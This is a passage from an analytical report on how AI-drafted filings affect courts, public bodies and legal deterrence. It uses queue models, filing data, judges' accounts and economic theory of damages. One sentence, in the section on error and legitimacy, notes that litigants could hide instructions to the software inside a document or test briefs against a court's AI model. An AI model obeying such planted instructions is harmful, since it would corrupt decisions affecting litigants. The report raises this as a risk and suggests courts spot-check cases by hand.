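If spending stayed constant while the price of a page fell by 90%, lawyers would file ten times as many pages. Shah and Levy found that docket entries per case rose by 38% for self-represented cases and 23% for cases with lawyers on both sides. In the contest model, price cuts of only 28% and 19% would produce increases of that size. These figures count filings and orders rather than pages, so they would not reflect longer documents.

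The rise in activity in cases with lawyers on both sides is better evidence of a race, because lawyers already know how to draft. Shah and Levy warn that such a race could take up more of judges' attention without resolving more disputes. But in self-represented cases, activity rose in the simple categories and stayed flat in the complex ones, where a race should be strongest. That looks more like beginners learning to file motions than opponents trying to outwrite each other.

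Spending data show no sign of savings either. According to Zhang and colleagues, revenue at the 100 largest US law firms rose by 13% in 2025. At the 50 of those firms with available data, hours rose by 0.1% and hourly rates by about 9%. Litigation hours at large firms were above their 2019 level in 2025 and stayed strong through the third quarter of 2026. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its pre-2020 trend in 2025.

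These figures are consistent with productivity gains going into more work, but also with other explanations. Household spending was already 8.7% above trend in 2021, before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients are moving routine work to cheaper firms, which raises the average rate at the expensive ones. The number of federal cases with lawyers on both sides or with no self-represented party also grew by 21% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, so total spending could rise without any single case costing more.

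The contest model predicts spending per dispute, which none of these series measures. Fee requests could provide that data. When a law or contract makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, the winning lawyers give the judge an itemised list of hours and rates. Researchers could compare requests from 2022 and 2026 in cases with the same kind of claim and a similar sum at stake. If the bills are about the same size but cover more motions, the savings have gone into trying to outdo the other side.

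## What more filings do to courts with a fixed number of judges

A law firm that receives twice as many motions can hire more lawyers or buy better software and bill the client, but a legislature decides how many judges a court has. When filings increase, those judges have to spend less time on each case or let cases wait longer, including the cases of people who wrote their own papers without AI.

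### Why the number of judges hardly moves

Congress sets the number of federal judges. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. Levin's *Beyond Techniques of Case Management* recounts that Congress authorised 85 more judgeships in 1990, when a Senate committee complained of a shortage. Congress passed nothing on that scale in the next three decades. In 2024 both houses voted for 66 more seats, but President Biden vetoed the bill. New seats are hard to agree on partly because the president in office fills them. State legislatures usually set the number of state judges, and the budget often limits it.

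Judges can leave much of the reading to other people, but they usually have to make the final decision themselves. Staff in the clerk's office check each filing and enter it on the docket. Law clerks, often recent graduates, research the law and draft rulings. Magistrate judges, whom the district judges appoint for eight-year terms, supervise discovery, hold settlement talks and recommend rulings, but they can decide a whole civil case only if both sides agree.

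Filings from people without lawyers take judges extra work. Since the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling in *Haines v. Kerner*, federal judges have had to read them generously, looking for a valid claim in the facts even if the writer has named the wrong law. Some are handwritten and take judges a while to decipher, according to Kim (2026) in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*. Judges have to put this effort into weak cases too, because they can't tell which cases are good without reading them. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. People without lawyers file about a third of the roughly 342,000 new federal suits and appeals each year, a count that seems to include prisoners.

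Not everyone accepts that courts are short of judges. *The Price of Judicial Economy in the US* points out that a backlog can have other causes, and that a shortage in one court is weak evidence of shortages in others. Resnik (2024), a Yale law professor who wants Congress to spend more on courts, notes that federal and state court filings had been falling in recent years. Some courts therefore probably had spare capacity when AI-drafted cases began to arrive.

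### How a small rise becomes a long wait

Spare room matters a great deal, as a simple queue shows. Suppose a court can finish 100 cases a month. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the court handles them in order. The standard formula for such a queue is

*average time to completion = 1 month ÷ (cases the court can finish a month − cases that arrive a month)*

| New cases a month | Unused capacity | Average time to completion | Cases pending, on average |
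|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 5 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 30 days | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 90 cases a month, the average time doubles. At 95, it is four times the original. Delays grow even though the court has enough capacity for all the cases, because cases come in bunches and judges can't save free hours from a quiet week for a busy one. With less slack, each bunch takes longer to clear. Above 100, the average never settles. At 105, for example, the backlog grows by five cases every month until something changes.

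The proportions in this example are more useful than the number of days, which is low because one judge decides cases back to back. Most of a real case's duration is spent waiting for the parties, and the case returns to the judge's queue with every motion. Federal courts also put criminal cases first because a statute sets deadlines for them, so civil cases absorb most of any delay.

Longer filings slow a court as more filings do, because they reduce the number of cases a judge can finish. If each case takes 10% more work, the court can finish about 91 a month instead of 100. With 80 new cases a month, the average time from filing to resolution rises from 1.5 days to 2.8. If new cases also rise to 90 a month, it reaches 33 days, 22 times the starting point, though the court could manage either change alone.

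Reducing the work per case helps just as much. If clearer drafting cut that work by 10%, the court could finish 111 cases a month and take in 90 new ones with no added delay.

Shah and Levy found no slowdown in federal courts up to the end of 2025, at least as measured by the share of self-represented cases that end early. The docket data don't show whether those courts still had spare capacity or judges were spending less time on each case.

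### Delay as a brake on lawsuits

In 1989 the law professor George Priest argued, in *Private Litigants and the Court Congestion Problem*, that long waits discourage filing, an effect the queue example leaves out. Delay lowers the value of going to court, so some people settle and others never sue, which shortens the queue. Priest concluded that congestion stabilizes at a level people will tolerate, and that a court that speeds up will attract cases until much of the delay has returned. Widened roads attract more drivers in a similar way.

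Suppose that at the court that receives 90 cases a month and takes three days on average, each extra day of delay deters five filings a month. AI then makes suing cheaper, and ten more people a month would file if the wait stayed at three days. If delay deterred no one, the court would receive 100 cases a month, the most it can finish, and its backlog would grow without limit. Because delay does deter some people, filings level off at about 93 a month and the average time rises to 4.4 days. The longer wait deters about seven filings a month, which may include cases that would have been filed before AI made suing cheaper.

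Adding capacity shortens the wait, which in turn attracts more cases. If the original court gets enough help to finish 110 cases a month, the average wait should fall from 3 days to 1.5 with filings unchanged. But the shorter wait brings in five more cases a month, so the average settles at 2 days. The court keeps two-thirds of the improvement and hears more cases.

Bielen, Peeters and colleagues (2018), in *Backlogs and litigation rates*, state a stronger version of the theory, in which people's greater readiness to sue offsets reforms that cut delay. Guthrie and George (2004), in *Induced Litigation*, challenge the assumption that new judgeships and courthouses help a court manage its caseload. The one test with a clear result, *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000), partly supports the theory. It examined a court that had introduced a programme to reduce delay and found strong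 evidence that more people filed, as Priest would expect. But cases still reached settlement or a verdict sooner, and there was no evidence that the trial rate rose.

AI may add cases and also make delay less of a deterrent to filing. Waiting used to cost plaintiffs money because a lawyer had to keep the case alive through status reports and renewed motions. If a chatbot does that work, a plaintiff can file a case and then ignore it. Suppose each extra day of delay deters one case a month instead of five. The same ten additional claims then raise the average delay to 7.2 days instead of 4.4.

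Delay is also a poor way to choose which cases a court hears. Suppose an employee is certain to win $10,000 at a hearing three years away. She borrows at 20% a year, so the award is worth about $5,800 to her today. Her former employer borrows at 5%, so paying the award in three years is equivalent to paying about $8,600 today. They can settle for any amount between the two, but all of those amounts are less than she is owed. If the court adds 5% interest to the award, the employer no longer gains from waiting, but the claim is still worth only about $6,700 to her today.

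Delay therefore discourages people who need the money soon, whatever the merits of their case. It helps defendants who owe money, and a tenant facing eviction may gain months in the flat. It also helps a plaintiff like the builder who sued the blogger, because the blogger's worry and legal bills last as long as the case does. Debt buyers lose relatively little from delay, since most of their cases end by default and need no hearing.

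### What judges report

Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, told the *New York Times* that AI filings by people representing themselves are "an existential threat to the federal courts". His example, summarised in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, is especially useful because the same man sued with and without AI. Donald Sauve, 69, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. He wrote the first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month because it had no jurisdiction.

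Three months later he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. This time the complaint was neatly typed, and 50 more filings came with it, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposedly helpful precedents. Court staff had to catalogue every one. Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". AI did not improve Sauve's chances, because he had sued in the wrong court, but it multiplied the court's work in dismissing the case.

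Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, has had a better experience. She told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones people write themselves because she can usually understand the argument, though she still has to watch for invented cases and other errors. Litigants used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence, but now they rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently. Kim reports that many other judges also find such cases easier to decide.

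Other judges see both effects. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge in the federal court in Brooklyn, has seen better pleadings and better-informed responses to motions to dismiss, but has also had to deal with invented material. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, had to explain to a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop why ChatGPT was wrong about a $700,000 claim. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a man who used ChatGPT to help write his motions in a cross-border custody dispute with his former wife. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the Supreme Court issued an order in his favor.

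Schiltz and Braswell could both be right, since Schiltz is describing the number of documents and Braswell the time each one takes. Self-represented cases now produce 38% more docket entries than before AI. To spend the same time on each case as before, a judge would have to spend about 28% less time on each entry, and would still have more cases. Braswell's impression is that she is faster, but no one has measured by how much. The federal courts have run time studies before, to estimate how much work each type of case makes. Another one that compared AI-drafted filings with the rest would show how much time judges save, if any.

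Jennifer Bailey, a retired Florida judge, thinks courts should ask only whether a complaint states the facts and a valid claim, whoever or whatever wrote it. She also told a webinar that wider access to justice increases demand for it (Butler, 2026, *The tool isn't the problem*). A hopeless complaint ends quickly, but a clear one with a valid claim may need discovery, a hearing and a decision on the merits. As drafting improves, more of the new cases will be of the second kind, which takes more court time.

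### British tribunals and public bodies

British employment tribunals hear workers' claims against employers, often from people without lawyers. Claims rose 39% in the year to March 2026, and the tribunals are now listing hearings for 2029, according to *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026). In the queue example, a court already using more than 72% of its capacity could not keep up with a 39% rise. Chatbots may not account for all of the increase, since layoffs and changes in employment law also bring claims.

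The strain extends to bodies that handle complaints before they become lawsuits. Local government lawyers report that complaints that used to fill two pages are now often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*. At two minutes a page, a complaint that took four minutes to read now often takes 40, and the longest take almost seven hours. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same *Guardian* investigation, reports that some letters cite foreign court rulings that don't apply in Britain, and that an official still has to work out whether the letter contains a real grievance. A union for parliamentary staff told the *Guardian* that caseloads in some MPs' offices have at least doubled.

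In some places, the length of submissions seems to be a bigger problem than their number. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak.

The Housing Ombudsman, which hears tenants' complaints about social landlords, received 2,600 complaints in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Poor practice was plainly another cause of the complaints. Eichler (2025) reported that 72% of the repair complaints stemmed from failures such as missing records and delays. Chatbots may have made it easier for tenants to act on these real grievances.

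*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 such surges from 11 jurisdictions, including one at Britain's online service for money claims. It includes a case only if officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Justice and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases, and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. One set of submissions there ran to over 4,000 pages.

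Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their collection can't show how much of any rise AI caused, because it includes only surges that somebody blamed on AI. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT. They also found that the damage so far is moderate. Nearly all the surges came from people who generated text with a chatbot and submitted it by hand. An agent that finds the right form, fills it in and sends it could remove the remaining effort. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could appeal his council tax band with one click for about 12p.

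### Sorting and checking cases with AI

Public bodies have begun to use AI to keep up. In a quarter of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by introducing AI tools, nearly always for a single step such as grouping public comments. Wiltshire Council is considering AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. South Korean authorities introduced a service that checks whether a cited case number is genuine.

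The simplest use of AI in a court is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency, difficulty or type and sending each to the right person. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) describes two such tools that the Los Angeles Superior Court and a Stanford team have been building. One sends people without lawyers to services that fit their problem. The other helps check default judgments, and Worledge and colleagues tested it on law students. Since the court's own lawyers already spend only about four minutes on each file, the second tool may improve the checking rather than save time.

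David Engstrom, the Stanford law professor who leads the work, prefers tools that courts run themselves and that avoid complicated legal reasoning. Few courts have the technical staff to build them, and companies have trouble selling to 14,000 local jurisdictions with different systems. A tool that works well in Los Angeles may therefore take years to reach a small county.

Online tribunals save time by changing the procedure. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, takes small claims and disputes between owners in shared buildings. A person first answers questions online and receives information and letter templates for their situation. If that doesn't solve the problem, they apply to the tribunal, and the two sides try to negotiate. A case manager then tries to help them agree. Only the disputes that remain go to a human tribunal member, who usually decides from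 the written material without a hearing.

The system predates chatbots and needs no language model, because its questions follow fixed rules written by experts. Its form also discourages long filings, since separate boxes for the date, the sum and the broken promise leave little room for 200 pages. Some British bodies are also adopting word limits and fixed templates. Such formats disadvantage people whose problems don't fit the boxes.

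Shah and Levy propose loosening the restrictions on federal judges drafting rulings with AI, according to The Decoder. They would also send simple cases to magistrate judges or special procedures, and they raise the idea of a new lower tier of court that would decide the simplest cases mostly with AI.

### Judges and arbitrators who use AI

Judges are already allowed to use AI for some tasks, and the limits are mostly guidance. In July 2025, the US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that cautioned judges against delegating decisions to AI and told them to verify its output. That is looser than The Decoder's description of a ban on federal judges using AI to draft rulings. New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to approved tools, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rules on AI. Guidance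 for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summarising text but advises against it for legal research, and holds each judge personally responsible for what goes out under their name.

In a 2025 ruling, the British tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' papers, had checked the summaries, and had done the legal research and made the decision himself. Using AI this way shortens the reading, which is most of the extra work that more filings create for judges.

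If a model drafts rulings, how many more a judge can issue depends on how long the judge spends checking each draft. Suppose a short ruling takes a judge two hours to write and a model's draft takes 40 minutes to check properly. The judge can issue three times as many rulings. A judge who signs each draft after two minutes could issue 60 times as many, but would in effect be leaving the decisions to the model.

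Arbitrators have more freedom, because their authority comes from the parties' agreement rather than from a constitution. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which also handles many of the mass claims described earlier, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The system summarizes each side's claims, has the parties check the summary and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final. Construction is a sensible place to start, since both sides are usually businesses, the contracts are detailed and the association has many past awards to learn from. These disputes are very different from the cases filling the courts, where one side often has no lawyer and the key facts are in dispute.

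### Error, legitimacy and the right to a human decision

In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious mistakes. Both told a senator that members of their staff had used AI in the drafting. Lawyers in the two cases caught the errors, but a self-represented tenant would be much less likely to notice that a quotation in the ruling against her was invented.

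Defenders of AI reply that its decisions should be compared with the ones courts make now. The review of Los Angeles default judgments showed that courts already grant some that they should have refused or reduced. An AI reviewer with a lower error rate would help the defendants in those cases, most of whom never appeared. This argument is strong for routine checks against fixed requirements, but weaker where a case depends on whom to believe, because nobody has a list of right answers to check either the judge or the model against.

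Errors by a model can also be more alike than errors by people. When judges misread different rules, other judges may notice the disagreement, but if one model misreads a rule in 10,000 cases, every court that uses it gets the same wrong answer. Litigants who can buy the same model could also exploit it. A company could test fifty versions of a brief on it and file the one that got the most favorable result, or hide instructions to the software in the text of a document. Courts can reduce these risks by having staff re-decide a random sample of cases by hand, which uses up some of the saved time.

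Legitimacy is a separate objection to AI judges, since people may reject a correct decision if they think the process was unfair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people rated legal proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and reasons they could follow. Most of the gap seemed to come from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough, which evidence of good performance might ease. But participants were reacting to imagined cases, and someone who has just lost their home may care more about whether a human or an AI decided the case.

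Many people also can't realistically expect a patient human judge. An employee whose hearing is three years away, or a debtor who loses by default in four minutes, gets little of what people value in a day in court. A court could offer such people the choice of an AI decision next month and see whether they prefer it.

One view is that a person who loses their wages or home has a right to have their case considered by someone answerable for the decision, however accurate or popular automated decisions are. Many legal systems protect some version of this right. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects. According to the preamble of the European Union's AI Act, the final decision in court must remain a human one. In US federal court, the Constitution guarantees a jury in most suits for damages and a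 judge with life tenure unless the parties agree otherwise, so a mostly automated tier would need their consent.

Consent has worked as a basis for letting magistrate judges decide cases, but consent in a consumer contract is weaker. In 2025 a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to throw out the award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT. Even if the contract had bound him to arbitrate, he had never agreed to let ChatGPT decide his case.

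The usual compromise is to let AI decide first and give the loser a fresh hearing before a human. Many small claims courts already let the loser have a new hearing before a judge. The time saved depends on how many losers ask for one. Suppose a judge needs an hour for each of 1,000 small cases. If AI decides them all and 10% of the losers ask for a human, the judge spends 100 hours instead of 1,000. But a chatbot can draft the request for free. In the German social courts, claimants now challenge refusals more often because it has become easy, though Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances have improved. If 80% of the losers ask, the judge spends 800 hours, and most people have waited through two decisions instead of one.

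## What happens to the incentive to obey the law

The prospect of a lawsuit influences how most employers, landlords and companies treat people. When suing is cheaper, those who cause harm are more likely to have to pay for it. Whether this deters wrongdoing depends on how much they would have to pay, and on how much less they would pay if they obeyed the law.

### The standard calculation

Jeremy Bentham described the basic theory in the 18th century, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. A person who might harm others compares the cost of preventing the harm with

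*expected payment = chance of having to pay × award*

Deterrence is at the right level when the expected payment equals the harm. People then take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent and skip those that cost more.

Suppose a company's carelessness costs each affected customer $1,000, and one customer in ten sues and wins. If the award is $1,000, the company expects to pay $100 per customer, so it won't spend $200 per customer to prevent the harm. An award of $10,000 raises the expected payment to $1,000, which equals the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle. Under it, a violation with a 25% chance of punishment calls for a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use the same reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant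 chance of escaping liability.

If AI legal work leads five customers in ten to sue and the award stays at $10,000, the company expects to pay $5,000 per customer, five times the $1,000 harm. It would spend up to $5,000 to prevent that harm, or it might withdraw a product that most customers like. Calandrillo (2012) warns that excessive punitive damages have this effect and also raise prices. With half the customers suing, the right award is $2,000. Slower courts would offset part of the increase in expected payments, because delay makes an award cheaper to pay.

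The multiplier principle has a flaw when private people do the enforcing, because a larger award also brings more suits. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, point out that if one victim in ten sues and the law multiplies damages by ten, all ten may sue and each collect ten times the loss. They look for the multiplier that makes injurers pay for all the harm plus the legal costs of the victims who sue:

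*multiplier = (harm to all victims + legal costs of those who sue) ÷ harm to those who sue*

The multiplier appears on both sides of the formula because it affects who sues. The table solves the formula for an average harm of $1,000, assuming that many harms are small, a few are large, and injurers always owe damages.

| Cost of suing | Right multiplier | Victims who sue |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2.35 | 43% |
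| $1,000 | 1.76 | 57% |
| $100 | 1.10 | 91% |

As suing gets cheaper, the right damages multiplier falls towards one. If the cost of suing fell from $1,000 to $100 and the law kept the multiplier at 1.76, injurers would pay about $1,760 in damages per accident, while the harm and the victims' legal costs would total less than $1,100.

Hylton and Miceli used RAND Corporation data on American lawsuits to estimate that, for proper deterrence, damages should be multiplied by about two in injury law as a whole and by 1.5 for car accidents. They found no case for multiplying malpractice damages. The estimates are rough and old, but they suggest that ordinary injury awards, which usually just cover the loss, have been too low to deter properly. Cheaper lawsuits would bring deterrence in these cases closer to the right level without any change to the awards. Too much deterrence is mainly a risk under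 laws that already award more than the loss.

### Laws written for rare lawsuits

Several US federal laws do this. The Copyright Act allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per copied work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls and texts, sets damages of $500 per violation and lets a judge triple them for wilful violations. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules, an underpaid worker can usually recover the missing wages, the same amount again and a lawyer's fee.

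The table shows, for each award, how often a violation must end in payment for the average payment per violation to equal the harm. The harm figures are assumptions, and the wage figures leave out lawyers' fees.

| Violation | Harm | Award | Share that must end in payment | Expected payment if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a photograph without a licence | $100 | $750 | 13% | $225 |
| One unwanted automated call | $5 | $500 | 1% | $150 |
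| Underpaying a worker | $4,000 | $8,000 | 50% | $2,400 |

If 30% of violations ended in payment, the caller would pay 30 times the harm on average, while the employer would still profit from cheating. A fixed sum can be many times a small loss, so even a modest rise in suits can push deterrence past the right level. Double damages can't do so unless more than half of the victims collect.

Legislators had other reasons for fixed sums, such as sparing plaintiffs the difficulty of proving a small loss. Damages that exceed the harm also matter less for some kinds of conduct than for others. Hylton and Miceli note that if an act is never worth the harm it causes, there is no economic reason to avoid punishing it too heavily. Fraudulent robocalls fit that description. But a pharmacy's prescription reminders are useful, and the risk of owing $500 for each one texted to a customer's old number may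 lead it to stop sending them. The website trackers behind the wiretap campaigns described earlier fall somewhere between the two.

Fee awards, by contrast, shrink when people sue without a lawyer. An employer who owes $4,000 and loses to a worker whose lawyer charged $3,500 pays $8,000 plus that fee, or $11,500. If the worker uses a chatbot instead, the employer pays only the $8,000. The number of successful suits would have to rise by 44% to keep the employer's expected payment the same.

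### Rules that depend on the price of lawyers

Abramowicz argues that much of American law depends on lawsuits being expensive, though judges and legislators seldom acknowledge it. Some rules will adjust by themselves because judges already weigh cost when they apply them, such as when they decide how much discovery is reasonable or whether a class action makes sense. Other rules don't have judges weigh cost in each case. Courts enforce the fine print in consumer contracts partly because examining each clause for fairness would take a lot of litigation. In 2007 and 2009 the Supreme Court made complaints easier to dismiss. Many commentators think it wanted to reduce frivolous suits, but it didn't present the change as a response to rising costs, so a fall in costs gives later judges no obvious reason to reverse it.

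Criminal sentences work like the $10,000 award. According to scholars Abramowicz cites, legislatures often set sentences higher than they think necessary so that prosecutors can offer a discount for pleading guilty. Prosecutors offer discounts partly because they lack time to try every case. If AI gives them more time, some defendants could serve sentences that legislators never expected anyone to serve.

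Only a small percentage of people who believe their employer discriminated against them pursue a claim, partly because of the cost. If legislators wanted all of them to have a remedy, Abramowicz argues, cheaper lawsuits would carry out the law as written. But legislators may have granted some broad rights because they expected little enforcement. Copyright owners, for instance, can't practically pursue every minor copy. If they could, Abramowicz thinks there would be a case for narrowing the right, either by statute or by letting judges expand the defence that the copying was trivial.

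It is often hard to know which situation a law belongs to, because legislators rarely record how many suits they expect. Abramowicz proposes that judges start stating their assumptions about cost in their rulings. A judge who upholds a harsh contract term could write that reviewing such terms would currently cost more than it is worth, and a later judge could rely on that statement once the cost has fallen. This would help with doctrines that judges control, but it would do little about a fixed award of $500, which generally only the legislature can lower.

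### When careful companies pay too

A company's incentive to be careful comes from the difference between what it would pay in claims if careless and if careful, so higher expected payments don't always strengthen the incentive. Suppose a company expects to pay $5,000 a year if careless and $500 if careful. Care saves it $4,500, so it will take precautions that cost $4,000. Then cheap filing brings in many weak suits, and the expected payments rise to $6,000 and $3,000. Care now saves only $3,000, so the company drops the precautions even though it faces more suits.

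The economists Ivan Png, in 1986, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in 1989, developed models of legal error with this result. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, surveys them. When the choice is simply whether to obey, and nothing else differs between the two companies, the reward is

*reward for care = (chance of paying if careless − chance of paying if careful) × award*

Courts weaken the incentive to obey the law both when they let careless people off and when they make careful people pay. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found, in theory and in an experiment, that punishing the innocent can reduce deterrence more than letting the guilty go. They studied crime, but a risk-averse company might react similarly to a lawsuit.

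Raising the award enough to double both payments would restore the reward for care in the example, because the careless company would pay $12,000 and the careful one $6,000. But the careful company would then pay twelve times what it paid at first, and might leave the business.

The cost of suing has protected careful companies. Schwartz explains that a company can escape suits altogether by being careful enough that its victims' cases are too weak to be worth filing. The table applies this to the filing rule from the start of the report, with the cost of suing falling from $3,500 to $900. It leaves out settlements and the company's own lawyers.

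| Harm | Company | Victim's chance of winning | Expected payment, suing costs $3,500 | Expected payment, suing costs $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Careless | 60% | $0 | $2,400 |
| $4,000 | Careful | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| $20,000 | Careless | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | Careful | 15% | $0 | $3,000 |

For the small harm, a company's reward for taking care rises from nothing to $2,400, because victims with good cases can now afford to sue. For the large harm, the reward falls from $10,000 to $7,000, because victims could already afford to sue careless companies and the new suits are all against careful ones. Cheaper lawsuits should therefore improve behaviour most where claims are small, provided that courts reject most weak claims.

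If a law firm sends an identical demand to every shop in a town without checking for violations, careful and careless shops pay the same legal fees to answer it. These fees work like a tax on keeping a shop and don't change the reward for care. A sender who first tests each shop's website for violations at least gives shops a reason to fix theirs.

Legal uncertainty can also make people too careful, as John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in the 1980s for choices of degree, such as how fast to drive. Suppose carelessness raises the chance of a $100 injury from 25% to 75%. Careful driving prevents $50 of expected harm but saves the driver $75 in expected damages, because a careless driver has to pay for every accident and a careful one pays nothing. Since falling just below the standard is so expensive, a driver who can't predict where the court will set it drives slower than necessary.

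Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady objected that courts should hold people liable only for the harm their carelessness caused. In Kahan's example, a court wrongly requires an eleven-foot fence around a cricket ground, and the owner has built a ten-foot one. The owner should pay only for damage from balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped. The eleventh foot costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the owner still builds ten. Schwartz suspects that courts limit damages this way when they can tell which injuries care would have prevented, and award damages for all the injuries when they can't.

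Png's model probably fits duties with a clear answer, such as paying the minimum wage, while Calfee and Craswell's fits product safety or medical care. If AI brings more weak suits, people would violate the first kind of duty more often and take more defensive precautions under the second. Schwartz complained in 1998 that the theory had produced no useful predictions because nobody knew how often courts make each kind of mistake. The federal outcome data only partly answer that question. Judges still dismiss most self-represented cases, which suggests that careful defendants rarely lose to them, but those defendants still have to pay for their defence.

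### Why people sue too much or too little

Shavell argued in 1982 that a person's reason to sue can be stronger or weaker than society's interest in the suit. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) extended the argument to settlement and spending on trials. Plaintiffs ignore the legal costs that their suits impose on others, which leads to too many suits, but they also gain nothing from the accidents that the threat of suits prevents, which leads to too few.

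Hylton and Miceli give an example based on Shavell's 1982 article. An accident costs the victim $100 and happens 75% of the time if a company takes no care. Care costs the company $20 and cuts the chance of an accident to 25%. If nobody sues, the company takes no care, and the total expected cost is $75. The middle row of the table shows their example, and the other rows and the last column extend it. The company always owes damages for an accident.

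| Care cuts the chance of an accident to | Total cost if nobody sues | Total cost if suits cost $61 a side | Total cost if suits cost $20 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $75 | $22.22 | $21.40 |
| 25% | $75 | $75.50 | $55 |
| 70% | $75 | $166.50 | $105 |

In every row the victim sues, because $100 is more than either $61 or $20. In the first row suits are very valuable because they lead the company to prevent nearly all accidents, so hardly anyone needs to go to court. In the last row care would prevent so few accidents that the company doesn't take it, and suits only move money from one side to the other at a cost. In the middle row suits do slightly more harm than good at $61 a side and are clearly worthwhile at $20.

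If suing cost more than $100, nobody would sue even in the first row, and there would be too few suits. Cheap legal work fixes that, but it also lets people file the wasteful suits in the last row. A court can't tell from the number of filings which kind it is getting. The table also leaves out the judge's time and the longer wait for everyone else, so it understates the harm from wasteful suits.

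Hylton and Miceli acknowledge that minimising total cost can mean barring victims from court and letting injurers harm people without paying. Someone who thinks the law should put correcting wrongs first would want the victims in the last row to get their $100 too.

### Wages and small consumer claims

For unpaid wages, too little enforcement is a larger problem than too much. Stansbury (2025) calculated in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage* that typical US firms would have reason to pay the legal minimum only if they expected a 47% to 83% chance that the Department of Labor would catch them, or a 25% chance that a worker would sue successfully. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, puts the chance of a federal investigation at 0.5% in an undated post, *Protecting Workers by Prosecuting Wage Theft as a Crime*.

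Because the penalties are low, the chance of detection must be high to deter violations. Most first-time violators who did not act wilfully only have to pay the wages they owe, according to MIT Sloan. For such an employer, underpaying workers is like taking an interest-free loan that it will probably never have to repay. Among repeat or wilful violators, 13% had to pay a penalty of more than $1 per dollar of back wages. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, also counted ten criminal convictions from 2005 to 2016, when the Department of Labor found nearly 3,000 wilful violations.

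The 25% figure implies that losing a worker's suit costs a typical firm about four times what it saved, presumably because lawyers' bills come on top of the doubled wages. Suppose 2% of underpaid workers sue successfully now and AI raises the share to 10%. If all who sued had lawyers, the firm's expected cost would rise from 8 to 40 cents per dollar of wages withheld. If the additional workers sue without lawyers and the firm pays them only double wages, the cost rises to 24 cents. Underpaying would still be profitable either way, so a fivefold rise in these suits would bring deterrence closer to the right level without overshooting it.

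A rise that large is far from certain. Hylton and Miceli count stress and damage to a working relationship among the costs of a lawsuit, and a chatbot does little to reduce either. A worker who fears losing shifts may not sue, even with a good complaint. Former employees have less to lose and are more likely to use the tools.

Small overcharges are even harder to deter. Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by $30 each. If 1% of them claimed and won their money back, the company would return $300,000 and keep $29.7 million. Free legal work would change little, because few people will spend an evening recovering $30. A fixed award of $500 would help, but 6% of the customers would have to collect it before the company lost what it had gained. If the share collecting it rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the company would pay $5 million, a sixth of its gain. Large fixed awards therefore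 still make sense for small losses spread over many people, as long as few of them sue.

### Resetting the awards

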